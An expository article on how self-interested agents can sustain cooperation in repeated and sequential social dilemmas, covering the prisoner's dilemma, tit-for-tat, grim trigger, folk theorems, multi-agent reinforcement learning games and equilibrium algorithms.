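# Cooperation through self-interested reciprocity in repeated and sequential social dilemmas

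## Social dilemmas, repeated play and the selfish objective

In a social dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. For example, either of two neighbouring petrol stations can take the other's customers by undercutting its prices, but if both do so, neither makes a profit. One solution is reciprocity, in which each party cooperates as long as the other does. The prospect of losing that cooperation gives both a reason to continue. Game theorists, biologists and computer scientists have studied whether reciprocity can work between parties that care only about their own payoff, using the prisoner's dilemma as a shared example.

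In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A player receives T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. The payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S, and their usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Player's own payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
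|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Defection scores more in either column, 5 against 3 or 1 against 0, so it strictly dominates cooperation. A selfish player can choose it without guessing what the partner will do, and two such players get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) separates two motives for defecting, greed (present when T exceeds R) and fear (present when P exceeds S). The prisoner's dilemma has both. The paper also requires that 2R exceed T + S, so that steady cooperation (6 points a round between the two players) beats taking turns at exploiting each other (5 points).

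### Repeating the game

When the same two players meet repeatedly and remember each other's moves, a player can reward or punish a move in later rounds. How much that matters depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight a player gives the next round relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, 3 points in the next round are worth 2.7 now, and 3 points in every round forever are worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.

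δ can also be the probability that the game continues after each round. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models in social dilemmas, uses it this way. The first round is certain, the second happens with probability δ, and the third with probability δ², so the expected length of the game is 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which is ten rounds at δ = 0.9 and two at δ = 0.5. The calculation is the same under both interpretations of δ, because a player who adds up expected points weights each round by the probability of reaching it.

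A strategy in a repeated game is a complete plan, with a move for every possible history. After two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma there are already sixteen histories, and a strategy must cover each of them. Simple rules can do so all the same. Always-cooperate and always-defect ignore the history. Tit-for-tat, famous from Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, is to cooperate first and then copy the partner's last move. Grim trigger is to cooperate until the partner defects once, then defect for ever. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are both forms of conditional cooperation, which Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, describe as cooperating when a certain condition holds. Over five rounds, undiscounted, a player using the strategy on the left earns these totals:

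| | vs always-cooperate | vs always-defect | vs tit-for-tat | vs grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Always-defect | 25 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Tit-for-tat | 15 | 4 | 15 | 15 |
| Grim trigger | 15 | 4 | 15 | 15 |

Always-defect earns 25 from an unconditional cooperator but only 9 from a conditional one (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other four). Tit-for-tat and grim trigger have identical rows because none of these partners defects and then returns to cooperating. The two strategies differ against a partner that defects only in the second round. A tit-for-tat player defects in the third round, cooperation resumes in the fourth, and both players finish with 14. A grim-trigger player defects in every round after the second, so the partner finishes with 8 and would earn nothing in further rounds for as long as it kept cooperating.

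A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Two players who always defect are in one, because a player who cooperates in some round gets 0 instead of 1 in that round and doesn't affect later rounds. Papers disagree about whether two tit-for-tat players are in one. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, list the pair among the Nash equilibria of the repeated game. Peysakhovich and Lerer write that it is not an equilibrium, since the best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate. By the definition above, Foerster and colleagues are right if δ is high enough. At δ = 0.9, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat both earn 30 against tit-for-tat, so switching gains nothing. A player who defects once gets 5 and then 0, slightly less than the 3 and then discounted 2.7 from cooperating.

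The tit-for-tat pair is not subgame perfect. Subgame perfection is a stricter requirement that the strategies form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, so that all threats are credible. If one player defects by accident, tit-for-tat requires the other to retaliate, and the two then take turns defecting. The retaliator receives 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a discounted total of about 26.3. Ignoring the defection would restore mutual cooperation, which is worth 30, so a selfish player would not carry out the threat. Grim trigger is subgame perfect at δ = 0.9 because, once someone has defected, each player expects the other to defect for ever, and defecting in response yields 1 per round instead of 0. The folk theorems are general results about which outcomes such threats can support in repeated games.

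### Cooperation as a course of behaviour

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each move is labelled as cooperation or defection. Leibo and colleagues object that real dilemmas are seldom like this, because people cooperate or defect over stretches of time, by degrees, and with a partial view of what the other side is doing. They propose the sequential social dilemma, which is based on a Markov game, where the players' joint actions yield rewards and move a shared state to the next state. Each player follows a policy, a rule that maps what the player observes to an action, and cooperation is a property of whole policies. T, R, P and S become the long-run returns from pairing cooperative and defecting policies with each other. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some starting state, those returns satisfy the inequalities of an ordinary social dilemma.

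The effects of a policy can be delayed. In Gathering, one of the games in the paper, two players collect apples and can also fire a beam at each other; two hits remove the victim for a while. Hitting the other player earns no direct reward, but it can let the shooter later collect apples alone. Leibo and colleagues found that learning agents with a higher discount factor used the beam more readily, except where apples were very plentiful. This result complicates intuitions from the matrix game, where patience gives weight to the threat of retaliation, because in Gathering patience also raised the value of attacking.

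Researchers also have to define cooperation. For Gathering, Leibo and colleagues measured how often a policy used the beam and set two thresholds. They counted a policy as cooperative below the lower threshold, as defecting above the higher one, and as neither in between. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the definition to larger groups with Schelling diagrams, which plot the payoffs to one more cooperator and to one more defector against the number of cooperators among the other players. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a suite of such games for testing learning agents, use these diagrams to check that their environments are social dilemmas. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, instead defined cooperative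 policies as those that maximise the sum of the two players' payoffs. They think this definition is natural for symmetric games but concede that unequal situations may call for a different standard. The definition matters for reciprocity in particular because a conditional cooperator has to judge whether its partner is cooperating, and two agents with different standards could each take the other for a defector.

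Coins, a game that Lerer and Peysakhovich designed, is an example of such a dilemma. Two players, one red and one blue, move on a 5 × 5 grid where red and blue coins appear. A player scores 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The game ends with a small probability at each step and lasts 500 steps on average. Total payoff is highest when each player takes only coins of its own colour, but a player gives up a point for every coin it leaves for the other.

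The average payoffs in this game form a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there is one red coin and one blue coin, and that when both players want a coin, each gets it half the time. Two players who take only their own colours earn 1 each, while two greedy players earn 0 each on average. When a greedy player meets a restrained one, the greedy player earns 1.5 and the restrained one loses 0.5. These payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, but no single step on the board is a defection, since a step towards a blue coin may also be a step towards a red one. The board also doesn't show who took which coins earlier. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that a player who sees only the current state cannot reciprocate, because reciprocity requires some memory of how the partner has played.

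### Changing the objective or leaving it selfish

Can agents that care only about their own payoff sustain cooperation in social dilemmas by making it depend on how the other side behaves? Another question is why a designer would rely on selfish agents at all, when the designer could give them a welfare-regarding objective, one that counts the partner's payoff as well as their own.

The case for doing so is that selfish agents may settle on defection even where better equilibria exist. Foerster and colleagues report that naive learners, which improve their own reward while treating the other agent as a fixed part of the environment, learn to defect with high probability in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Rewarding both agents with the sum of their payoffs removes the conflict between their interests. It also makes training easier. Lerer and Peysakhovich observe that the pair then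 amounts to one agent controlling both players, so the standard convergence guarantees apply. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017), Peysakhovich and Lerer show that making a single agent care about its partners' rewards can raise that agent's own long-run payoff. But players in a Stag Hunt defect only out of fear, not greed, since nobody wants to exploit a partner who is sure to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner of such an agent would defect to get the payoff of 5.

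The main reason to leave an agent's objective selfish is that the agent serves its owner. Someone who uses an agent to bargain or trade may not accept one that takes 3 points instead of 5, let alone 0 instead of 1, out of regard for a stranger. Tewolde and colleagues likewise object that prompting or fine-tuning language models to be prosocial works only if users and providers are willing to do it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models that willingness. In its model, people choose between an AI agent that can only cooperate and one that can also defect, and each side sees which agent the other has picked. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, reports mixed evidence on real behaviour. In some bargaining experiments, people acted more fairly through a programmed agent than in person, but other studies of delegation found more selfishness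 and even cheating.

Shared rewards also cause technical problems. Hughes and colleagues note that an agent rewarded with the group's total gets credit for what others did, a problem that worsens as the group grows, and that in practice the agent may not have access to the others' rewards. The two approaches can still be combined. Lerer and Peysakhovich use summed rewards to train a cooperative policy, then build an agent that drops the policy when its partner cheats.

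### Reciprocity as strategy and as taste

People often reciprocate because they dislike unfairness, which should be distinguished from reciprocating to raise one's own payoff. Hughes and colleagues use a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which for two players takes a player's own payoff and subtracts α times the amount by which the partner is ahead, or β times the amount by which the player is ahead. In the prisoner's dilemma, this can produce conditional cooperation even in a single round, with no future at stake. Defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 − 5β and cooperating is worth 3, so a player with β above 0.4 prefers to cooperate. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −5α and defecting is worth 1, so the same player defects.

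Over a few rounds, such a fair-minded player could look exactly like a selfish one using tit-for-tat. In a round that both knew was the last, the selfish player would defect, while the fair-minded one might still cooperate. But a preference for reciprocity doesn't guarantee cooperation. In the model of *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, some people are conditional cooperators by preference, but if their share of the population falls below a threshold, the only equilibrium without AI agents is that everyone defects.

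Hughes and colleagues built two kinds of aversion, to being ahead and to being behind, into groups of five learning agents. In their game Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the field to clear waste from the water supply. Agents averse to being ahead learned solutions in which two of the five cleaned steadily. However, most of the group had to share the aversion, and the paper calls these agents "quite exploitable". In Harvest, where picking too many apples destroys the stock, a single agent averse to being behind was enough. It fined the agents that picked too many, and the fines consumed much of the group's gain.

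### How researchers have framed the choice

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, take agents' fundamental preferences as given and leave the problem of aligning a machine's preferences with its owner's to alignment research. They distinguish an individual perspective, which concerns how one agent can reach its goals among others, from a planner's perspective, which concerns the rules and institutions that would serve a whole population. Selfish reciprocity belongs mostly to the individual perspective, but a planner can also use it by arranging for the same parties to meet again, which can improve welfare without changing anyone's objective.

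Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, had earlier complained that researchers on learning agents ran several aims together. Of the five they identify, two concern how agents ought to learn. The "cooperative" aim is decentralised control, where a designer writes all the agents, they share a payoff, and none is free to deviate. The "non-cooperative" aim is to find how a single agent can earn a high reward among others that it does not control. A selfish reciprocator serves the non-cooperative aim, and how well it does so depends on which partners it is likely to meet.

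They also warn that regret, a seemingly reasonable measure of selfish learning, can rule out reciprocity. An agent has regret if some fixed action would have earned more against the moves its partner actually made. Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate for ten rounds earn 30 each. Constant defection against ten cooperative moves would have earned 50, so each player has a regret of 20. A learner that drives regret to zero therefore ends up always defecting. But a player who had actually defected in every round against tit-for-tat would have earned only 14, because the partner would have started defecting too.

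## When repetition makes cooperation an equilibrium

Two selfish players can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if they give enough weight to later rounds. The weight needed depends on the payoffs and on how each player responds to a defection.

### The grim-trigger threshold

Suppose both players use grim trigger. A player who always cooperates receives R in every round, for a discounted total of R/(1 − δ). A player who defects receives T once. The partner then defects for ever, the best reply is to defect too, and every later round yields P, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

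R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for δ is 2/4 = 1/2, where cooperating and defecting both give a total of 6. Defecting later doesn't help, because the player faces the same choice in every round. If δ is the probability of another round, a δ of 1/2 means the game lasts two rounds on average. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium even in a short relationship, provided neither player knows which round is the last.

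A player can always get at least P per round by defecting, so permanent mutual defection is the worst punishment a partner can threaten. No other threat can therefore sustain steady mutual cooperation at a lower δ.

For the pair to be subgame perfect, grim trigger must also require a player who defects by accident to keep defecting. Otherwise that player would cooperate in the next round with a partner who is certain to defect, and get 0 instead of 1.

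### Tit-for-tat needs more patience

A tit-for-tat player resumes cooperation one round after the partner does, so the partner can also cheat by alternating between defection and cooperation. The resulting payoffs of T, S, T, S and so on are worth (T + δS)/(1 − δ²).

The partner of a tit-for-tat player needs to compare only cooperating throughout, defecting throughout, and alternating between the two. The tit-for-tat player's next move depends only on the partner's last one, so in each round the partner faces either cooperation or defection. A move that is best in one of these situations is best every time that situation recurs.

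Cooperation does at least as well as constant defection under the same condition as for grim trigger. It does at least as well as alternation if R(1 + δ) ≥ T + δS, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 in the running example. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in a Nash equilibrium when δ is at least the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). These are the discounted totals against a tit-for-tat partner:

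| δ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 2/3 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

At δ = 0.6, grim trigger sustains cooperation but tit-for-tat does not, because alternating between defection and cooperation against tit-for-tat earns slightly more than always cooperating. The fraction (T − R)/(R − S) is below 1 only if 2R exceeds T + S. Leibo and colleagues include this as an additional condition in their definition of a social dilemma. Without it, no player, however patient, would prefer steady cooperation to alternation.

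In two papers, Lerer and Peysakhovich deny that two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium. They prefer always-cooperate as a reply to tit-for-tat, but it only earns the same payoff as tit-for-tat would, so it doesn't rule out the equilibrium. The tie does make the equilibrium fragile, since either player could drift into unconditional cooperation without lowering its payoff, and the other would then gain by defecting. None of this affects their main reason for recommending tit-for-tat, which is that an agent that commits to it gives a patient partner a reason to cooperate, whatever strategy the partner uses.

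The main weakness of the tit-for-tat pair is that it is generally not subgame perfect. After an accidental defection, retaliating leads the players to take turns defecting, while letting it pass restores steady cooperation. Retaliating yields at least as high a total payoff only if δ is at most 2/3, but the equilibrium requires δ to be at least 2/3, so both conditions hold only when δ is exactly 2/3.

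Even at δ = 2/3, tit-for-tat by both players is not an equilibrium after a round in which both defect. Both would then defect for ever, which is worth 3 to each. A player who cooperated once instead would receive 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, which is worth 6. The pair of strategies is therefore not subgame perfect at any δ with these payoffs, and with other payoffs it is subgame perfect at one value of δ at most.

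### The folk theorem

Threats can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. The general result is the folk theorem, which concerns average payoffs per round that are feasible and individually rational. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) explains that the theorem got its name because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it.

Payoffs are feasible if the players can reach them through some pattern of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, these are all the weighted averages of (3, 3), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1). A player's minmax value is the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player who replies as well as possible. In this game it is 1, because the worst a partner can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect too. Payoffs are individually rational if every player gets more than the minmax value. Payoffs can meet both conditions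 even when one player averages almost 4.33 and the other barely more than 1.

According to the folk theorem, any feasible and individually rational payoffs are the average payoffs of some Nash equilibrium if the players discount the future little enough. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) give the standard proof in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. The players follow a pattern that yields the desired payoffs, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to the minmax value forever. The player gains once from departing but loses in every later round, so the total loss is larger than the gain when δ is close enough to 1.

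This threat may not be credible, because carrying it out can hurt the punishers too. In 1971, the economist James Friedman had proposed a simpler threat, in which everyone responds to any departure by switching permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. Each player is then making the best reply to the others, so nobody has a reason to stop. Friedman's threat can support any feasible payoffs that are better for every player than the one-shot equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin note that Friedman explicitly dealt only with Nash equilibria of the repeated game, but that his strategies are also subgame perfect. Tewolde and colleagues use a result of this kind as their theoretical reason to expect that repetition makes cooperation possible between rational language-model agents.

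In the prisoner's dilemma, Friedman's threat is grim trigger. The one-shot equilibrium payoff and the minmax value are both 1, so this threat alone can sustain every individually rational outcome. In some other games, the one-shot equilibrium gives a higher payoff than the minmax value, so returning to it is a milder punishment than holding a player to the minmax value. For example, when two firms repeatedly choose how much to produce, Friedman's theorem doesn't show that one firm can keep the other below its one-shot equilibrium profit.

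Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in two-player games the harsher threat can also be credible. After any departure, the players hold each other to their minmax values for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original pattern. If either player departs during the punishment, the punishment starts again.

In the prisoner's dilemma, players can punish any defection by both defecting for a few rounds before cooperating again. The defector gains 2 points immediately and loses 2 in each punishment round, so one round is not enough, because the later loss is discounted. Two rounds are enough if δ + δ² ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.62, so patient players don't need permanent punishment. Unlike tit-for-tat's threat, this one is credible, because the offender also defects during the punishment and the other player can do no better than defect.

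### Rewarding the punishers

With three or more players, they may not all be able to hold each other to their minmax values at the same time. Someone then has to accept a lower payoff to punish, and needs a reason to do so. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, showed that players who don't discount the future at all have such a reason if the others punish anyone who fails to punish, then anyone who fails to punish that person, and so on.

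Fudenberg and Maskin show that this chain of threats can fail when players discount future payoffs. In their example, a punisher loses 2 points in every round spent holding the offender to 0. The punishment for refusing to punish must therefore last longer than the original punishment, and the punishment for the next refusal must last longer still. But players who discount give little weight to distant rounds, so each extra round adds less to the threat.

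Their solution is to reward the punishers. If one player departs from the agreed pattern, the others hold the offender to the minmax value for long enough to cancel the gain. Everyone then moves permanently to a new pattern that gives each punisher a small bonus and the offender none. A punisher who shirks becomes the next target and forfeits the bonus. Since any loss from punishing lasts a limited number of rounds and the bonus lasts forever, a sufficiently patient player will punish.

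This works only if the punishers' payoffs can be raised without raising the offender's. Fudenberg and Maskin guarantee this with a condition called full dimensionality, which requires the set of feasible and individually rational payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. With three players, the set must be a solid rather than a flat surface or a line.

Fudenberg and Maskin also give a game in which the condition fails and so does the theorem. Three players each choose between two options, and all get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so the minmax value is 0. But all three always get the same payoff, so rewarding the punishers also rewards the player they punished. Whatever the three plan to do, at least two of them must choose the same option with probability at least 1/2. The third can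 choose that option too and expect at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that no subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game yields an average below 1/4, however patient the players are.

They call such games "quite degenerate", and social dilemmas are usually not like this, because one player can gain at another's expense. They also use rewards when a punishment requires a player to randomise. The other players see the punisher's action but not the probabilities behind it, and the rewards can be set so that the punisher is willing to randomise as required. All these results assume that every player sees every action.

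### Games in which the state changes

Markov games, also called stochastic games, give players many more ways to break an agreement, because a move can change which payoffs are available later. Dutta (1995) proved in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* that patient players can still support a similarly wide range of outcomes in a large class of these games.

*The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) studies irreducible games, in which no single player can prevent the game from moving, sooner or later, from any state to any other. The current state therefore has little effect on the distant future. As the discount factor δ approaches 1, the feasible payoffs and minmax values stop depending on the state, and a player can't escape punishment by steering the game to a safe state. In one example, firms compete and the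 state is each firm's know-how. Firms tend to gain know-how by making sales and lose it by forgetting, so no advantage is permanent.

The theorem can fail if a game has an absorbing state, which play never leaves once it has entered. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that any one-shot game can be the first period of a stochastic game whose second state is absorbing. If a prisoner's dilemma is followed by an endless state in which nothing the players do matters, the game is formally infinite, but neither player can threaten to punish the other later. Harvest, the apple-picking game that Hughes and colleagues used, carries a similar risk because players who have destroyed the stock of apples have no future harvest to protect.

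Irreducibility is also a strict condition. Coins is not irreducible in Fudenberg and Yamamoto's sense, because a player can stand still for ever, and the board then never reaches any state in which that player is somewhere else. The condition is meant to ensure that patient players' long-run payoffs don't depend on where they start. This may still be true in Coins, but it would have to be shown separately.

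### Possible but not predicted

The main objection to the folk theorem is that it allows too many equilibria. Mutual defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma at every δ. If players are patient, almost every outcome between mutual defection and mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, as are many outcomes that favor one player over the other.

Suppose players A and B follow a two-round cycle. Both cooperate in the first round, and in the second A defects while B cooperates. Each responds to any departure from the cycle by defecting forever. At δ = 0.9, A earns about 39.5 and B about 15.8, whereas steady cooperation would give them 30 each. B would get only 14 by defecting in the first round, and even less by defecting in the second. B therefore does better by accepting the exploitation, and the arrangement is subgame perfect.

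An equilibrium also doesn't have to involve mutual cooperation. At δ = 0.3, no threat can sustain steady mutual cooperation, but two players can take turns exploiting each other, because the one who gets 0 now expects 5 in the next round.

The theorem therefore shows that selfishness doesn't rule out cooperation, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation in a particular case. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, takes the pessimistic view that infinite repetition is not a satisfactory escape from the argument for defecting. Similarly, Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that giving learning agents the memory they need to reciprocate doesn't remove the equilibria in which both always defect, so agents that train against each other may still end up in one.

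Having many equilibria also creates a coordination problem, even between players who both want to cooperate, because their strategies may belong to different cooperative equilibria. Suppose A expects the lopsided cycle and B uses ordinary grim trigger. A defects in the second round as planned, B retaliates in the third, and both defect from the fourth round on. At δ = 0.9, each ends up with less than 15.

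Theorists have tried to reduce the number of equilibria by assuming that players prefer simple strategies because complicated ones are harder to carry out. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (2010) reports that in an earlier model by Dilip Abreu and Ariel Rubinstein, in which players choose simple machines to play for them, the set of equilibrium payoffs can be smaller than the folk theorem allows. That model did not let players randomise between machines, and when the paper allows them to, the folk theorem holds again.

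Another approach is to add a standard for choosing among the equilibria, such as efficiency or fairness. In the symmetric prisoner's dilemma, both standards favour mutual cooperation. In games where the players' positions differ, the players may disagree about which standard to apply, and selfishness doesn't determine which one they should use. Experiments are needed to find out which equilibrium people reach in practice.

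### Finding an equilibrium

An agent must work out a folk-theorem strategy before using it, which is manageable in two-player games. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) gives a method for two-player repeated games in which players care about their long-run average payoff. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table, and the resulting strategies need only finitely many internal states. Two-player games are easier because finding a minmax value is the same as solving a zero-sum game, in which one player tries to maximise a payoff and the other to minimise it, and efficient methods for solving zero-sum games already existed.

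In *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2012) extended the approach to games in which each round is itself a stochastic game of many moves. They regard the "daunting set" of equilibria as a drawback of the folk theorem. Their algorithm, FolkEgal, selects an equilibrium by looking for the egalitarian point, the outcome where the player who gains less over the minmax value gains as much as possible.

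FolkEgal first solves two zero-sum games to find each player's minmax value and the strategy for punishing that player. It then treats the two players as a single decision-maker who maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs. It searches for the egalitarian point by adjusting the weights, and each step at least halves the remaining search area. Finally, it adds the punishments as threats. If the players have nothing to gain from cooperating, it returns their defensive strategies instead.

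Munoz de Cote and Littman tested the algorithm on small grids, including one that resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two agents can walk three steps to a private goal or two steps to a shared goal in the centre. An agent gains 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. If both go for the shared goal, each has an even chance of getting it. The round ends when either agent reaches a goal.

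Methods that planned for the worst case or for a correlated equilibrium sent both agents to the centre, for an average of 46.5 each. With FolkEgal, each got 88.8. One agent walked to the shared goal and waited beside it until the other was ready to score too, and the agents swapped roles from round to round. The researchers had expected both agents to walk to their private goals and keep the centre as a threat.

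In another grid, based on the game of chicken, the correlated-equilibrium method gave the agents 88.3 and 43.7, while FolkEgal gave them 83.6 each. FolkEgal's total is higher, but the agent that could have had 88.3 has a selfish reason to object to the rule. FolkEgal also relies on threats about later rounds, so it offers no protection within a round or in a game played only once.

More players make the problem much harder. Borgs and colleagues proved that finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium of a repeated three-player game is, in general, as hard as finding one in a one-shot two-player game, a task for which computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm exists. Computing the minmax values first is not an easier route, since even approximating them closely is NP-hard with three players.

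The proof adds an onlooker, the "kibitzer", to a one-shot game. In each round, the kibitzer names one player and an alternative action. If that action would have earned the player more, the player pays the kibitzer the difference. If it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player the difference. All other payoffs are 0. Everyone in the new game can guarantee an expected payoff of at least 0, and the payoffs always add up to 0, so everyone gets 0 in equilibrium. The original players must then play a one-shot equilibrium in every round, because otherwise the kibitzer could profit by naming a better action. Repeating the game doesn't help the players, because there is no better outcome that they could sustain with threats.

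The hardness result is about games in general, and it matters less for social dilemmas. When defection is the dominant choice, the one-shot equilibrium is obvious, and any number of players can use it as Friedman's threat. In the three-player public goods game of Tewolde and colleagues, each player earns 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, and a lone free-rider earns 2. Grim trigger sustains full contribution if δ is at least (2 − 1.5)/(2 − 1) = 1/2. The hardness result also depends on simultaneous moves. *On The Equilibria of Alternating Move Games* (2009) gives an efficient method for finding approximate equilibria when any number of players move in turn.

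Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept Borgs and colleagues' proof but challenge its conclusion. The proof lets a player depart from the equilibrium in any way, including ways no realistic computer could work out. Halpern and colleagues argue that if limits on players' computing power matter for finding an equilibrium, they should also apply to departures from it. They also let players remember earlier computations. With these changes, and assuming that secure public-key encryption exists, they show how to find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time.

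In Halpern and colleagues' construction, the players follow a fixed sequence of moves until someone departs from it. The others then use their moves in the game to send each other encrypted messages and agree on a secret random number. They use this number to coordinate a punishment that looks random to the offender, who can't predict it well enough to escape. Punishing forever may again be an empty threat, so Halpern and colleagues also construct a version that meets a computational form of subgame perfection. That version limits the length of the punishment, and the players keep changing their encryption keys so that nobody gains much by breaking one.

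## What known endings, mistakes and hidden actions do to reciprocity in theory

The folk theorem assumes that no round is known to be the last, that players make the moves they intend, and that everyone sees every move. Dropping any of these assumptions weakens the threats that support cooperation, and game theorists have found partial remedies for each problem.

### A known last round

Suppose two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. In round ten, neither can be punished later, so both defect. In round nine, both know that nothing they do can change round ten, so they defect then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Each player ends up with 10 points instead of the 30 they would get if both always cooperated. Backward induction also leads to defection in every round of a thousand-round game.

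Cooperation can unravel even in a game without a last round. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the probability of another round falls gradually towards 1/2 but never reaches it. If the temptation to defect is so large that grim trigger needs a probability of 0.6 to sustain cooperation, cooperation must fail at some point, and players who foresee this defect from the start. If the temptation is slightly smaller, so that a probability of 1/2 is enough, the folk theorem holds.

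Backward induction also depends on common knowledge of the number of rounds, meaning that both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from this condition makes cooperation possible.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein has argued that people treat even short games with a known end as if they were infinite. Benoît and Krishna find it odd that otherwise rational players would see a twenty-round game as infinite. They add that the infinite model gives little reason to expect the change in behaviour that experimenters typically see near the end.

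### Giving players something to lose at the end

According to Benoît and Krishna, the various ways around backward induction all require a sufficiently severe threat in the final rounds. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has no such threat, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round.

Suppose the players have a third option, refusing to deal, and both get 0 in any round in which either refuses. A single round then has two equilibria, one in which both defect and get 1 each and one in which both refuse and get 0 each. In a ten-round game, the players can agree to cooperate for seven rounds and defect in the last three, but to refuse for the rest of the game if anyone defects early. A player who defects in round seven gains 2 points and then loses 1 in each of the last three rounds, so neither player wants to defect early. Each finishes with 24 points instead of the 10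 they would get from defecting throughout. The threat is credible because a player gains nothing by offering to deal with someone who refuses.

Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* that, under weak conditions, a long enough finitely repeated game has subgame-perfect equilibria that come close to any feasible and individually rational payoffs. The main condition is that each player gets different payoffs in different one-round equilibria.

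The players might not carry out such a punishment if they can talk. After an early defection, both would do better to drop the agreed refusals and get 1 per round instead of 0. *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1993) studies equilibria that hold even when players can renegotiate in this way. As the game gets longer, the set of payoffs from these equilibria shrinks either to a single point or to a connected set of efficient outcomes.

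Cooperation can also survive a known ending if players ignore small gains. If two grim-trigger players cooperate for all ten rounds, each passes up only the 2 points available from defecting in the last one. That averages 0.2 points per round, or 0.02 in a game of a hundred rounds. The economist Roy Radner called such a pair of strategies an approximate equilibrium if the average loss is below some small tolerance. Benoît and Krishna note that a small average loss can add up to a large total in a long game. If the total is limited instead, the loss may still be large compared with the points left to win. In round ten, the player passes up 2 of the 5 points still available. Benoît and Krishna prove a folk theorem for players who satisfy both standards, but it still requires players to be willing to forgo some gain, which a strictly selfish player is not.

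### Doubt about the partner

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, kept the fixed ending and the selfish player but assumed that player B assigns a small probability q to player A being able to play only tit-for-tat. If A ever defects after B has cooperated, B learns that A is selfish, and by backward induction both defect to the end.

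A can gain at most 4 points more than mutual defection would give by revealing this, however long the game is. The value of hiding it grows with the number of rounds left. While B is in doubt, B can cooperate until A first defects, risking a single sucker's payoff for a chance q of getting 3 points in every remaining round. A can benefit from that cooperation by imitating tit-for-tat.

With the usual payoffs, the proof implies that a selfish A plays tit-for-tat for certain whenever more than 6/q + 2 rounds remain. If the players also avoid equilibria that are worse for one of them and no better for the other, nobody defects until at most 6/q + 3 rounds remain. At q = 0.1 this is 63 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds both cooperate for at least the first 937.

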